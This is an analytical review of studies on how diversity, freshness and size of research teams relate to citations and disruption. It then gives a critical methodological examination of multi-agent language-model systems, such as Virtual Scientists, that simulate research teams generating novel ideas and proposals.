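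Teams with more varied expertise had a citation lead in the natural sciences, but in engineering and mathematics the difference was insignificant and sometimes negative. The citation lead was larger when a team was otherwise uniform. Among teams of five or more authors from a single institution, the most diverse fifth had 49.0% more citations than the least diverse fifth. International teams of two to four authors had no significant gain from more varied expertise.

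Zheng and colleagues compared only teams of the same size, which removed one source of error, and their result held when they excluded self-citations and when they analyzed each decade separately. These checks do not control for the authors' earlier success or funding. Mishra and colleagues, who controlled for both in biomedicine, found only a tiny positive link for expertise diversity overall and a negative one for distance between topics. Some of the 40.9% therefore probably reflects who joins mixed teams. Zheng and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

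### Disruption and team size

Citations show how much later papers used a piece of work, but not how they used it. Researchers who want to know whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it often use the disruption index, D. It sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite the references but not the paper (R). Then

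D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

Suppose a new paper has one reference. Seven later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both, and ten cite only the reference. Then D = (7 − 3) / 20 = 0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1, and positive scores count as "disruptive" and negative ones as "developing". According to *Displacing Science* (2024), 46% of papers have a positive score.

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) compared two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Most later work that cites the paper that introduced self-organized criticality does not cite that paper's references. By contrast, a 1995 paper by Davis and others on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero, is almost always cited together with the earlier work it built on, although it earned a share of the 2001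 Nobel Prize.

Wu and colleagues studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects and found that larger teams produced work that was cited more but was less disruptive. For papers, disruption fell by 70% as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but the solo papers were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and citations to their own work came later.

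Topic explains part of this, because a large experiment needs many people and usually tests an existing idea. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, controlling for the papers' content, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), also attributes most of the difference to people moving between smaller and larger teams.

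Two results complicate advice to keep teams small. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, so being small does not by itself make a team more disruptive. Unusual combinations of journals, a measure of novelty, became more common as teams grew to about eight to ten members and then declined, so the best team size for novelty on this measure differs from the best size for disruption.

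A paper can also combine distant ideas without displacing a dominant one. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) analysed 54,612 papers with at least 500 citations and found that those with atypical combinations tended to extend a dominant idea into more distant topics. The difference was small, about 0.06 in cosine distance between the least and most atypical papers.

### The dispute over reference lists

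The disruption index depends on how many works a paper cites. Suppose the authors in the example above add nine background references without changing their discovery. Four of the seven papers that cited their work but none of its original references cite one of the new references, and each new reference has ten citations from papers that don't cite the authors' work. Then F = 3, B = 7 and R = 100, so D falls from 0.2 to −0.04.

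Larger teams cite more works, which alone could make them look less disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reported that larger teams are still less disruptive after accounting for reference length, citations and historical time. They also reported that small teams need a decade or more to show their effect.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers and reached the opposite conclusion. The disruption index fell steeply as the number of references in a paper rose to about 30, then levelled off, and the curve was much the same for every team size. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size.

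That test is weaker than it looks, because cutting a list from 30 references to 10 at random removes the most important predecessor two times out of three. Later papers that cite both that predecessor and the new paper then seem to cite only the new paper. Solo authors' papers lose no references, so the deletion raises only the larger teams' scores. Huang and Xie treat the test as a diagnostic exercise, not proof of causation.

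They also proposed a new index, 1D, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. As evidence that 1D is better, they compared papers that had won prizes or similar recognition with ordinary papers. A random Nobel Prize paper outranked a random ordinary paper 98% of the time on 1D and 73% of the time on D.

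Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point out that the Bose–Einstein paper by Davis and others extended an earlier experiment, yet it scores as disruptive on 1D (+0.61) and as developing on D (−0.55). Of 107 Nobel papers that D classes as developing, 1D classes 106 as disruptive. Part of the reason is that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative 1D score, and most reference lists contain many little-cited works.

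The invented paper shows both problems at once. Four of its new references score 0.4 each on 1D and five score 0.5, so the average more than doubles:

| | One reference | Ten references |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index (D) | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| One-reference index (1D) | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The prize test is also doubtful because 1D gives higher scores to papers with more citations. If a fifth of the papers that cite a work also cite a given reference, and ten other papers cite only the reference, the 1D score is 0.30 for a work with 10 citations and 0.55 for one with 100. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and larger teams collect more of them. 1D's ability to distinguish Nobel papers from ordinary ones therefore shows that it detects importance, not disruption.

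Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references. Papers by several authors were more likely than solo papers to have D scores in the lowest 5%, especially if they had ten or more authors. This is better evidence than random deletion, but it covers only the developing end of the scale, and a paper also needs many citations to get a strongly negative score. It gives more support to the claim that large teams often extend influential work than to the claim that small teams overturn it.

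Team size may also be a proxy for how a team is organized. In the preprint *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue that disruption depends on this organization and not on the number of people. For now, the finding that small teams disrupt is contested and a poor basis for choosing the size of any team.

### New collaborators

Claims about the originality of mixed and newly formed teams rest on the same disruption index. Zheng and colleagues found higher disruption scores for teams with more varied expertise, mainly in small teams, but no consistent link between disruption and the mix of disciplines a paper cited. Both findings would be firmer if the comparison held the number of references fixed.

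A team's freshness is the share of members who have never published with anyone else on the team. A four-person team in which only two members have published together has a freshness of 0.5. In 482,566 papers from American Physical Society journals, disruption rose with freshness in teams of two, four and eight, as did the breadth of later work citing the paper. The pattern also held among authors with similar productivity, career age and distance between the literatures they cited.

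In the same journals, disruption scores fell with team size when every author had previously published with someone else on the team, but rose with size when none had. Only 4.6% of eight-author papers came from entirely new teams, compared with 54% of two-author papers. Large teams may therefore score lower partly because their members have more often worked together before.

The choice of project could also explain this pattern. Scientists who have an idea outside their usual work often need someone with a skill their old colleagues lack, while those continuing a familiar line of research do not. The new idea would then explain both the new collaborator and the high score. *Beginner's Charm* reports high disruption when beginners work with other early-career scientists or with co-authors whose own record is disruptive, and the choice of project may explain this result too.

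Other research favours lasting partnerships. *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025) reports that teams that keep working together learn to collaborate and become more successful, and that the benefit is greater when members differ in discipline, career age or earlier impact. This may be because members of mixed teams have more to learn about one another. *Team formation and team impact* (Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2022), which used citations as its measure, describes the best share of new members as unclear. That share may well depend on whether the measure is originality or citations.

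### Friction, and recognition that comes late

In *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, Specht and Crowston (2022) looked more closely at the drawbacks of mixed teams. They studied 22 working groups in environmental science and research data, which had 389 members from 28 countries and had published 157 articles. The members were largely volunteers who met for up to a week at a time over as long as four years. Specht and Crowston recorded members' disciplines, countries and gender, classified the journals that the groups cited and published in, and surveyed members about their satisfaction.

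Groups with more varied disciplines cited a wider range of fields and published in a wider range of journals, and groups with this wider range produced more articles. Citations per article rose with breadth up to a point, then fell. Satisfaction was lower in groups that cited more widely or had members from more countries, and higher in groups with more women or more publications.

Members were less satisfied in groups that brought together a broader range of literature. Diversity in the members' own disciplines had no significant link with satisfaction, and the estimate was positive. The common summary that mixed groups produce more but enjoy it less blurs this distinction. Members' comments suggest a reason for the dissatisfaction. In one group, researchers and staff from management agencies struggled with each other's terminology and eventually wrote a paper largely about it. Kilcullen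 and colleagues likewise list the lack of a common vocabulary among the usual problems of new research teams.

Specht and Crowston's estimates are fragile. They fitted seven predictors of satisfaction to 22 groups, about three groups per predictor, and chose the predictors by a stepwise procedure that tends to pick up chance patterns. They included groups in which as few as 20% of members had answered the survey. They also counted citations within one to ten years of publication, and acknowledge that broader work might catch up later. The falling side of the inverted U could therefore reflect slower citation as well as excessive breadth.

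Delayed recognition is a plausible explanation. Zheng and colleagues found no advantage for mixed expertise after two years, and they note that funders usually judge a project after three to five years. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) attributes slow recognition of novel work to its poor fit with prevailing ideas. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) cites evidence that highly novel articles appear more often in journals with lower impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

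Some interdisciplinary work may have less impact. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* argues the opposite, but it reviews earlier evidence that interdisciplinary physics programmes in the Netherlands had fewer citations than programmes at the core of physics. The gap shrank when researchers used relative citation measures. Fields differ in how often their papers cite others, so raw counts can put physicists who publish in other fields at a disadvantage.

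### What each study varied

Agent papers often cite these studies together as evidence that diversity helps, but they compared different things, and in none of them did researchers assign people to teams:

- Uzzi and colleagues compared papers by the journals they cited and by the number of authors.
- Shi and Evans compared papers by their keywords and cited journals, by the range of the authors' earlier journals, and by how far the authors had travelled from those journals to publish.
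- Zheng and colleagues compared teams of equal size by the distance between experienced authors' earlier fields.
- Research on fresh teams compared papers by the share of authors who had never worked with anyone else on the team.
- Wu and colleagues, Huang and Xie and Lin and colleagues compared papers by the number of authors.
- Specht and Crowston compared 22 groups by members' disciplines, countries and gender, and by the range of journals the groups cited and published in.

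## Virtual Scientists: agent teams modelled on real researchers

Virtual Scientists, a system by Su and colleagues, is the clearest attempt so far to apply findings about human research teams to AI. Agents given the profiles of real researchers form a team, discuss a topic and write the abstract of an imaginary paper. The system first appeared in the preprint *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and the final version appeared at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Su and colleagues report that moderately diverse, partly new and medium-sized teams produce the most novel ideas, and that this agrees with research on human teams.

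### Profiles and invitations

Su and colleagues modelled the first set of agents on the 156 authors in a database of computer science papers who had at least 50 papers and 50 co-authors. They split the papers at 2010, which left 85,217 past papers for the agents to search and 92,980 later papers for scoring. They modelled a second set on 3,169 authors from the Open Academic Graph, which covers many fields, and split those papers at 2020.

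An agent's profile is a few lines long. The profile of "Scientist0", for example, lists three affiliations, ten research topics such as data mining and access control, two earlier collaborators, and counts of 372 papers and 4,230 citations. Su and colleagues call the agents "digital twins" of the scientists, but the profiles contain none of the scientists' papers. All the agents in a team also run on the same language model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

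The system works in five steps, starting with the choice of collaborators. The program picks a team leader at random and looks up how often the leader has worked with each of the other scientists in a co-authorship matrix, a table with a row and a column for every scientist. The chance that the leader invites a scientist is the pair's count divided by the total of the leader's row. Su and colleagues add 1 to every entry so that leaders can also invite people they have never worked with. They did so because Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, had found more original work in teams of new collaborators.

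Suppose, for illustration, that Scientist0 has worked five times with each of the two earlier collaborators. Without the extra 1, each of them has a 50% chance of the first invitation and the other 153 scientists have none. With it, the row adds up to 6 + 6 + 153 = 165, so each earlier collaborator's chance falls to 3.6%, while each stranger has a 0.6% chance and the strangers together have 93%. In the larger database, the strangers together would have more than 99%. Adding 1 therefore makes most teams new unless the leader has many frequent collaborators.

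Su and colleagues also tried adding a random amount, the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The scores hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the average amount added was still about 1.17.

An invited agent can refuse. One turned down Scientist0 because their topics did not match and its own profile listed more citations (11,765). Such refusals make teams more uniform in topic, which partly undoes the effect of adding 1.

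### From topic to abstract

In the second step, the agents discuss a topic. They take turns in a fixed order, and each receives the leader's summaries of earlier rounds and all messages from the current round. An agent may also consult a scientist outside the team. In one published discussion, Scientist0 suggested "Data-Driven Design of Access Control Systems". The next agent, with a background in multimedia data, proposed "Multimedia Data-Driven Access Control". A third, with a background in video retrieval, extended this to "Multimedia Data-Driven Access Control for Pervasive Video Analysis". The second and third agents each added their specialty to the previous title, which combines fields but does not necessarily improve the idea.

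The third step is idea generation. The program retrieves past papers on the topic, and each agent either improves the previous idea or proposes a new one. The agent must include an experiment plan and rate its own idea from 1 to 10 on clarity, feasibility and novelty. The program keeps the three highest-rated ideas. In the published example, all three ideas had the same ratings (8, 7 and 9), so the ratings could not have ranked them.

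Next, the agents vote for the most novel of the three ideas. Each compares the ideas with related past papers and, as in a blind review, does not see the earlier discussion. In the one example that Su and colleagues chose to print, the choices were a data-mining method, a general approach to building security into systems, and a unified method for designing secure systems. The unified method won by three votes to one, but three of the four agents gave reasons that fit an idea they had not chosen. One voted for the unified method because it used "relational methods for knowledge discovery", which describes the data-mining idea.

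Finally, the leader drafts an abstract and the other agents revise it in turn. The agents are told to include the most important findings, but nobody has run an experiment, so the abstracts contain invented results. One on tooth decay in children reports randomized trials with 500 patients and a 42% drop in treatment failures.

### A novelty score that mostly reflects citations

Su and colleagues score each abstract with three measures. Two use embedding distance, in its straight-line (Euclidean) form:

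- **Distance from past papers** is the average distance to the five most similar past abstracts. A larger distance is better.
- **Distance from later papers** is the average distance to the five most similar later abstracts. A smaller distance is better, on the reasoning that a good new idea anticipates where research went next.
- **Citations of similar later papers** is the average number of citations of the five most similar later papers.

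They divide each measure by the average for papers from the same year, then combine the three:

overall novelty = distance from past papers × citations of similar later papers ÷ distance from later papers

In an invented example, abstract A proposes something unusual that few people later worked on. Its distance is 0.50 from past papers and 0.45 from later papers, and similar later papers have the average number of citations (1.0). It scores 0.50 × 1.0 ÷ 0.45 = 1.1. Abstract B is on a fashionable topic. Both of its distances are 0.42, but similar later papers have four times the average number of citations, so it scores 4.0. B's novelty score is almost four times A's, even though B is closer to past work.

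The real scores behave similarly. *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a follow-up system, reports all three measures for 14 combinations of system, model and field. The first distance divided by the second was always between 1.0 and 1.15, while the citation measure ranged from 2.1 to 10.1. The combined score is therefore close to the citation measure alone, and a team can raise it by choosing a popular topic.

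Two abstracts that Yu and colleagues print, one by Virtual Scientists and one by the follow-up system, show how much this matters. Both propose an eight-week gratitude and mindfulness programme for breast cancer patients who have reconstructive surgery, with measurements of "neural plasticity" and "opportunity recognition". Based on the published measures, overall novelty is 6.8 for the first and 16.1 for the second. The second differs less from past papers (0.31 against 0.35), but later papers similar to it had 2.5 times as many citations as those similar to the first.

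Su and colleagues compared the score with human judgment on 200 of the system's computer science abstracts. Three researchers in the field rated each abstract's novelty, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.52 with the score. The score accounts for about 27% of the variation in the ratings. If both follow a bell curve, the abstract with the higher score is also the one people find more novel in about two pairs out of three. The score is good enough to detect large differences between averages, but it only weakly supports a claim that 50% diversity beats 75%. The abstracts also came from various experimental conditions, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between good and very poor set-ups.

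The score is also hard to compare across fields. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) points out that papers lie closer together in some fields than in others, and that accuracy falls severely when a test mixes ideas from several fields. The experiments with the Open Academic Graph mix fields in this way. This is a particular problem for research on diversity, because a mixed team may choose a topic in a sparser field and get a different score for that reason alone. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes an alternative that compares an idea's isolation with that of its nearest neighbours.

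### Against a single agent

Su and colleagues compared Virtual Scientists with AI Scientist, which uses a single agent. Both systems worked on the same topic, a small language model called NanoGPT, with roughly equal computing budgets. The single agent reflected on its idea for 50 rounds, while the team of four agents held five rounds of discussion. Ten doctoral students in computer science rated the abstracts from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written them.

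| Language model | Human novelty rating, single agent | Human novelty rating, team | Citation measure, single agent | Citation measure, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.94 | 5.24 | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.66 | 4.08 | 2.12 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.88 | 4.18 | 2.11 | 3.36 |

The students rated the team's ideas as more novel with all three models, which is the best evidence for the system. The gain was only 6% to 11%, though, compared with 17% to 59% on the citation measure. Replacing the smaller Llama model with GPT-4o raised the novelty rating by more than a point, about three to four times the gain from using a team.

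Having several agents does not by itself explain the advantage, because HypoGen, which also has several agents, had lower novelty ratings than the single agent with all three models. Virtual Scientists differs from AI Scientist in its profiles, vote and method of revising abstracts, and any of these could account for the advantage.

Su and colleagues left the distance from past papers out of this comparison. Yu and colleagues included it, and the single agent did best, with distances of 0.51 and 0.53 using the two Llama models, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for Virtual Scientists. The team's abstracts were thus closer to earlier work, although the students rated them as more novel.

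### Where the score peaks

Su and colleagues then varied the make-up of the teams. They defined diversity as the proportion of members who specialize in distinct research topics, and freshness as the proportion who have not worked together before.

| Feature | Values tested | Best result for agents | Trend in human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0% to 100% | 25–50% in teams of four, 50–75% in teams of eight (distance from past papers) | Chance of a hit rises gradually with the range of authors' earlier journals |
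| Freshness | 0% to 100% | 50%, especially in teams of eight | Originality rises with freshness, more so in larger teams |
| Team size | 1, 4, 8, 10 and 100 | 8 | Disruption falls with size, or rises, depending on the index |
| Rounds of discussion | 1 to 7 | 5 | None cited |

The overall novelty score also rose and then fell with diversity. Su and colleagues write that this "mirrors" the findings of Uzzi and colleagues and of Shi and Evans. But Uzzi and colleagues measured the journals that papers cite, and Shi and Evans found no peak in the mix of a team's members. The results match only loosely, in that all of them support combining different kinds of knowledge.

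The human evidence on freshness contradicts the agents' result, since Zeng and colleagues do not find that an intermediate level is best. The two studies also can't have measured the same thing in small teams. Su and colleagues report a result for teams of four with 75% freshness, which is impossible under the definition used for human papers, because if three members have no earlier co-author on the team, neither does the fourth.

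It is also unclear what freshness could mean for agents. Two agents that the program labels as earlier collaborators are named in each other's profiles, but they have no memory of working together. They probably also have similar topics, since scientists tend to write with people in their own area. The freshness experiment may therefore be partly a second experiment on topic diversity.

Su and colleagues' peak at a team size of eight does not match the finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop, although they say it does. Under the pattern that Wu and colleagues found, a single agent should have done best. Huang and Xie found the opposite pattern, a rise with size, which does not match a peak either. The agents' result is closer to the peak in unusual journal combinations that Wu and colleagues found at about eight to ten members. This may be a coincidence, since Su and colleagues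 tested no size between four and eight or between ten and 100.

The effect of the number of rounds is even harder to interpret. These are the overall novelty scores, each averaged over 20 runs:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 1.75 | 0.90 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 3.40 | 2.91 | 2.53 |
| Eight agents | 3.48 | 3.67 | 3.97 | 3.56 | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.43 |

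With four agents, the score halves from the first round to the second and then more than doubles. No theory of discussion predicts this, so much of the pattern is probably noise, and the peak at five rounds could be too. Su and colleagues attribute the decline after that to "fatigue and reduced engagement". Language models do not get tired, although a longer discussion could degrade their output in other ways.

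The effects of other changes to the system are at least as useful to a designer. Teams of eight scored 2.41 on the many-field database without access to past papers and 4.65 with full access. Letting the leader decide when to end each discussion raised the score of a four-agent team from 3.26 to 3.49 and cut the number of agent turns from 80 to about 57. On average, leaders ended the topic discussion after 2.4 rounds and idea generation after 4.5.

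### Later papers in the training data

Llama 3.1 was trained on text written up to December 2023, while the "later" computer science papers date from 2011 to 2014. Its training data may therefore include the papers whose ideas the agents are supposed to anticipate. An abstract can score well because the model has already learned which ideas became popular.

Su and colleagues give three reasons why this leak doesn't threaten their conclusions. All the teams they compare run on the same models, so the leak should help every team equally. The models also could not accurately reproduce the abstracts of existing papers. Finally, when they used 30,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 as the later papers, which the model cannot have seen, scores fell only slightly, for example from 3.40 to 3.35 after five rounds.

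The first reason holds only if every kind of team draws equally on what the model has memorized. A larger team, or one with profiles on fashionable topics, may draw on more of it. The second reason uses too strict a test, because an abstract can benefit from resembling a later paper without copying it.

The test with new papers is the right kind of check, but it covered only four-agent teams with different numbers of rounds, not diversity, freshness or team size. Its baseline may also be mislabelled. Su and colleagues label the seven baseline scores as results for papers from 2021 to 2023 in the Open Academic Graph, but all seven are identical to the four-agent scores in the table above, which seem to come from the computer science data. Yu and colleagues list 3.40 as the system's computer science result, and the eight-agent score of 4.23 differs from the 4.65 that Su and colleagues report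 for the Open Academic Graph. If the baseline does come from the computer science data, the test compared two different databases and cannot show how much leakage matters.

### Different backgrounds, identical answers

Yu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Virtual Scientists, noticed that agents with different backgrounds sometimes gave identical answers with nearly identical reasoning during the novelty vote. In their example, two agents who each received the same eight papers chose idea 2 for the same stated reason. When each received only two papers, one chose idea 1 and the other chose idea 2. They do not report how often such matching answers occurred.

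A likely explanation is that the papers fill most of the prompt and the profile only a few lines, so two agents running on the same model receive almost the same text and return almost the same answer. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that adding agents may not solve this. Scores like overall novelty can't detect the problem because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains, novelty checks penalize overlap with past papers but not overlap among the model's own ideas. Twenty runs that produced the same good abstract would therefore still have a high average score.

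Yu and colleagues changed two of the five steps. Their "dynamic knowledge exchange" replaces the sequential discussion of ideas. Each agent except the leader first proposes an idea alone, so no idea depends on who went first. Then each of the other non-leaders revises it. The leader merges the revisions, and the agent that proposed the idea writes the final version. In a team of four, this gives three ideas with two revisions each.

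The second change, "dual-diversity review", gives reviewers different backgrounds and different papers to read. The program divides the related papers evenly among the agents, so with eight papers and four agents, each agent reads two. Each agent ranks the ideas and states its confidence from 1 to 10, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. With three ideas, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0, and each agent's points are multiplied by its confidence divided by 10.

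In a hypothetical vote among three agents, two rank idea A first and idea B second, with a confidence of 5. The third ranks B first and A last, with a confidence of 10. A scores 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, while B scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3. B wins although most agents preferred A, so the method depends heavily on whether a model's confidence is meaningful. Dividing the papers among the agents also means that an agent may vote for an idea already published in a paper assigned to another agent.

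The profiles alone had not made the agents' votes differ enough, so the remedy was to give the agents different information. According to the information account, this is how diversity should help.

Yu and colleagues report that their system scored higher on overall novelty than Virtual Scientists in both fields they tested. In computer science, the score rose from 3.40 to 4.49 with the smaller Llama model. But the two older systems' citation measures and distances from later papers are identical to those in Su and colleagues' comparison on NanoGPT, so Yu and colleagues probably copied them. Su and colleagues used a search engine to find the papers for that comparison, while Yu and colleagues used the computer science database. The health sciences results are more trustworthy because there were no earlier figures to copy. The gains there were 6% with the smaller Llama model, 3% with QwQ-32B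 and 28% with the larger Llama model.

Nearly all of the gain came from citations. Compared with Virtual Scientists, the follow-up produced ideas that were closer to past papers in computer science and only slightly further from them in health sciences.

Yu and colleagues also removed each new component in turn. The full system scored 4.49, and it scored 4.42 without the exchange of ideas and the same without the vote. The scores varied more than this with the number of rounds. They were 4.61, 4.35, 4.56, 4.30 and 4.49 after one to five rounds, so the experiment can't show that either component helps. A single round did as well as five, unlike in Virtual Scientists, where four agents scored 1.75 after one round and 3.40 after five.

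Teams with identical backgrounds did worst and those with 25% diversity did best, with 50% and 100% slightly behind. This loosely matches Su and colleagues' result for teams of four, although the two studies share a database and a scoring formula. The peak in team size was less clear than in Su and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they doubled the team from four agents to eight.

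## Agent teams of mixed disciplines and seniority: quality against variety

Two studies by largely the same group at the National University of Singapore gave agents different disciplines and career stages, and their conclusions look contradictory. *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen et al., 2025) found that teams of mixed disciplines wrote the best research proposals, while all-junior teams did no better than a single agent. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen et al., 2026) found that proposals from mixed-discipline teams were the most alike and those from all-junior teams the most varied. Both used the same writing model (DeepSeek-V3), the same 20 topics from a machine-learning conference and much the same prompts.

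### Which teams wrote the best proposals

The 2025 study compared a lone agent with five kinds of three-agent team. One had no assigned roles, and another had a senior leader who gave tasks to two collaborators. The interdisciplinary team was always an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher. The mixed-seniority team had a senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a first-year doctoral student, and the all-junior team had three first-year students. Two judge models gave these overall scores out of 10:

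| Proposals written by | Judge: Qwen3-32B | Judge: o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Team without roles | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| Team with a leader | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| Interdisciplinary team | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| Mixed-seniority team | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| All-junior team | 7.73 | 7.56 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that differences in background drive quality, that a leader acts as a catalyst, and that a team needs expertise to benefit from discussion. Their evidence for a leader is weak because they compare the leader-led team with the lone agent. The leader-led team scored only 0.11 points higher than a team without roles with one judge, and 0.02 higher with the other.

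Longer discussion raised scores as much as mixing disciplines or seniority did. When a team without roles talked for eight rounds instead of five, its score from o1-mini rose from 7.96 to 8.09, the same score that the interdisciplinary and mixed-seniority teams got after five rounds. Adding a fourth or fifth agent made practically no difference.

### What the human raters saw

Two graduate students with experience in AI research checked the judge models' scores. They also compared 40 pairs of proposals, each with one by a lone agent and one by a team, without being told which was which. They preferred the team's proposal in 35 pairs (87.5%). They did not compare different kinds of team with each other, so the ranking of the five teams is based only on the judge models' scores.

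The lone agent also had fewer turns. Each agent speaks once per round, so in the four rounds before the write-up a lone agent produces four contributions and a team of three produces twelve. Chen and colleagues did not test a lone agent with twelve turns. Teams scored higher when given extra rounds, so some of their advantage over the lone agent may come from extra computation.

The prompts also favoured the teams. The lone agent's prompt described its knowledge as limited and instructed it to admit in each section that, for example, "multi-agent debate could refine it". Teams had to refer to specific points from their discussion. A rater could therefore often guess which proposal came from a team, and might mark down a proposal that repeatedly admitted shortcomings.

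The all-junior team's low score has a similar explanation. Its agents run on the same model as the senior ones and know as much, but the prompt described them as students with "LIMITED KNOWLEDGE" and told them not to write beyond their experience. The score may be low only because the model followed this instruction.

By contrast, the prompt asked the interdisciplinary team's writer for a method that "truly FUSES" principles from biology and medicine. The team's largest gain over the lone agent was in "integration depth", one of the qualities the judges scored, where it got 8.87 against 7.30. The scores are decent evidence that these instructions produce proposals that judge models like, but weaker evidence that mixing disciplines produces better ideas.

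### Counting distinct proposals with the Vendi score

In a 2026 study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Chen and colleagues examined how much proposals from the same kind of team differ from one another. Their main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains.

To calculate it for n proposals, a program turns each proposal into an embedding and enters the cosine similarity of every pair in an n-by-n table, K. It then finds the eigenvalues of K/n. These are numbers that describe how the table's content divides among independent directions of meaning, and here they add up to 1, as shares do. With eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the score is

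V = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)).

This is the same calculation as the effective number of groups, with eigenvalues in place of group shares. For two proposals with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

| Similarity of the two proposals | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 0 (nothing in common) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

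A set of three identical proposals and a fourth that has nothing in common with them scores 1.75, the same as a team split 3 and 1. Real scores are harder to read as counts because all the proposals concern machine learning and follow one template, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. The score is most useful for comparing sets of the same size and format.

### Better on average, more alike as a set

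Chen and colleagues pooled the proposals from all 20 topics and calculated one Vendi score for each kind of team. They also had a judge model score 60 proposals per kind of team for quality:

| Team | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-junior | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| With a leader | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed-seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
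| Without roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

DeepSeek-V3 judged proposals it had written itself, so its scores deserve less trust than those of the 2025 judges. But it ranked the five teams for quality in the same order as they did. The studies agree on quality and appear to conflict because the second also measured variety.

A team with diverse members does not necessarily produce varied proposals. Each interdisciplinary team has three disciplines and therefore a Gini impurity of 0.67, the highest possible for three members. But every interdisciplinary team has the same three disciplines, so the teams do not differ from one another in disciplinary makeup. A mix of disciplines can improve each proposal and still make the proposals more alike.

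An invented example shows how a team can produce better but less varied proposals. A laboratory asks two teams for four proposals each, on the same four topics. The interdisciplinary team turns each topic into a medical application. Its proposals average 8.5 for quality, but every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The junior team stays closer to each topic, and its proposals average 7.9, with a similarity of 0.2 between pairs. The Vendi score is 1.42 for the first set and 3.79 for the second.

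Something like this seems to have happened, judging by the titles. "Multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in the interdisciplinary team's titles, although the topics included reinforcement learning, robotics and learning theory. Its neuroscience proposals kept returning to computer models of how connections between brain cells change, with some clinical use added. The junior teams' neuroscience proposals covered attention, memory replay and alternatives to the standard training method for neural networks. Across all topics, the interdisciplinary team's titles used only 729 different words out of 10,411 in total, while the junior teams' titles used 958 out of 6,146.

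Within single topics, the interdisciplinary team scored 2.20 and the junior team 2.75. That gap is 25%, compared with 74% when all topics are pooled. Much of the pooled gap therefore seems to arise because the interdisciplinary team's proposals on different topics resembled one another. This points to the fixed choice of biology and medicine as a major cause. Drawing different disciplines for each run would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

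The interdisciplinary proposals could score highest on novelty and still be the most alike because the judge's ratings, like the novelty score for Virtual Scientists, do not penalize repetition across proposals.

Someone who wants one proposal should prefer the higher average, while someone who wants to explore a field needs a varied set. Variety can also help if a few proposals are outstanding, but there is little sign of that in the judge's scores. Junior proposals varied little in quality (a standard deviation of 0.3 around a mean of 7.88), so the best of them scored about as well as typical interdisciplinary ones.

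### Variety per agent as teams grow

Chen and colleagues also varied team size from three to seven and divided the Vendi score by the number of agents. This ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which they describe as a sharp loss of efficiency. The score rose, however, from an average of 3.09 per topic with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from dividing by a larger number. If the score had stayed at 3.09, the ratio would have dropped to 0.44.

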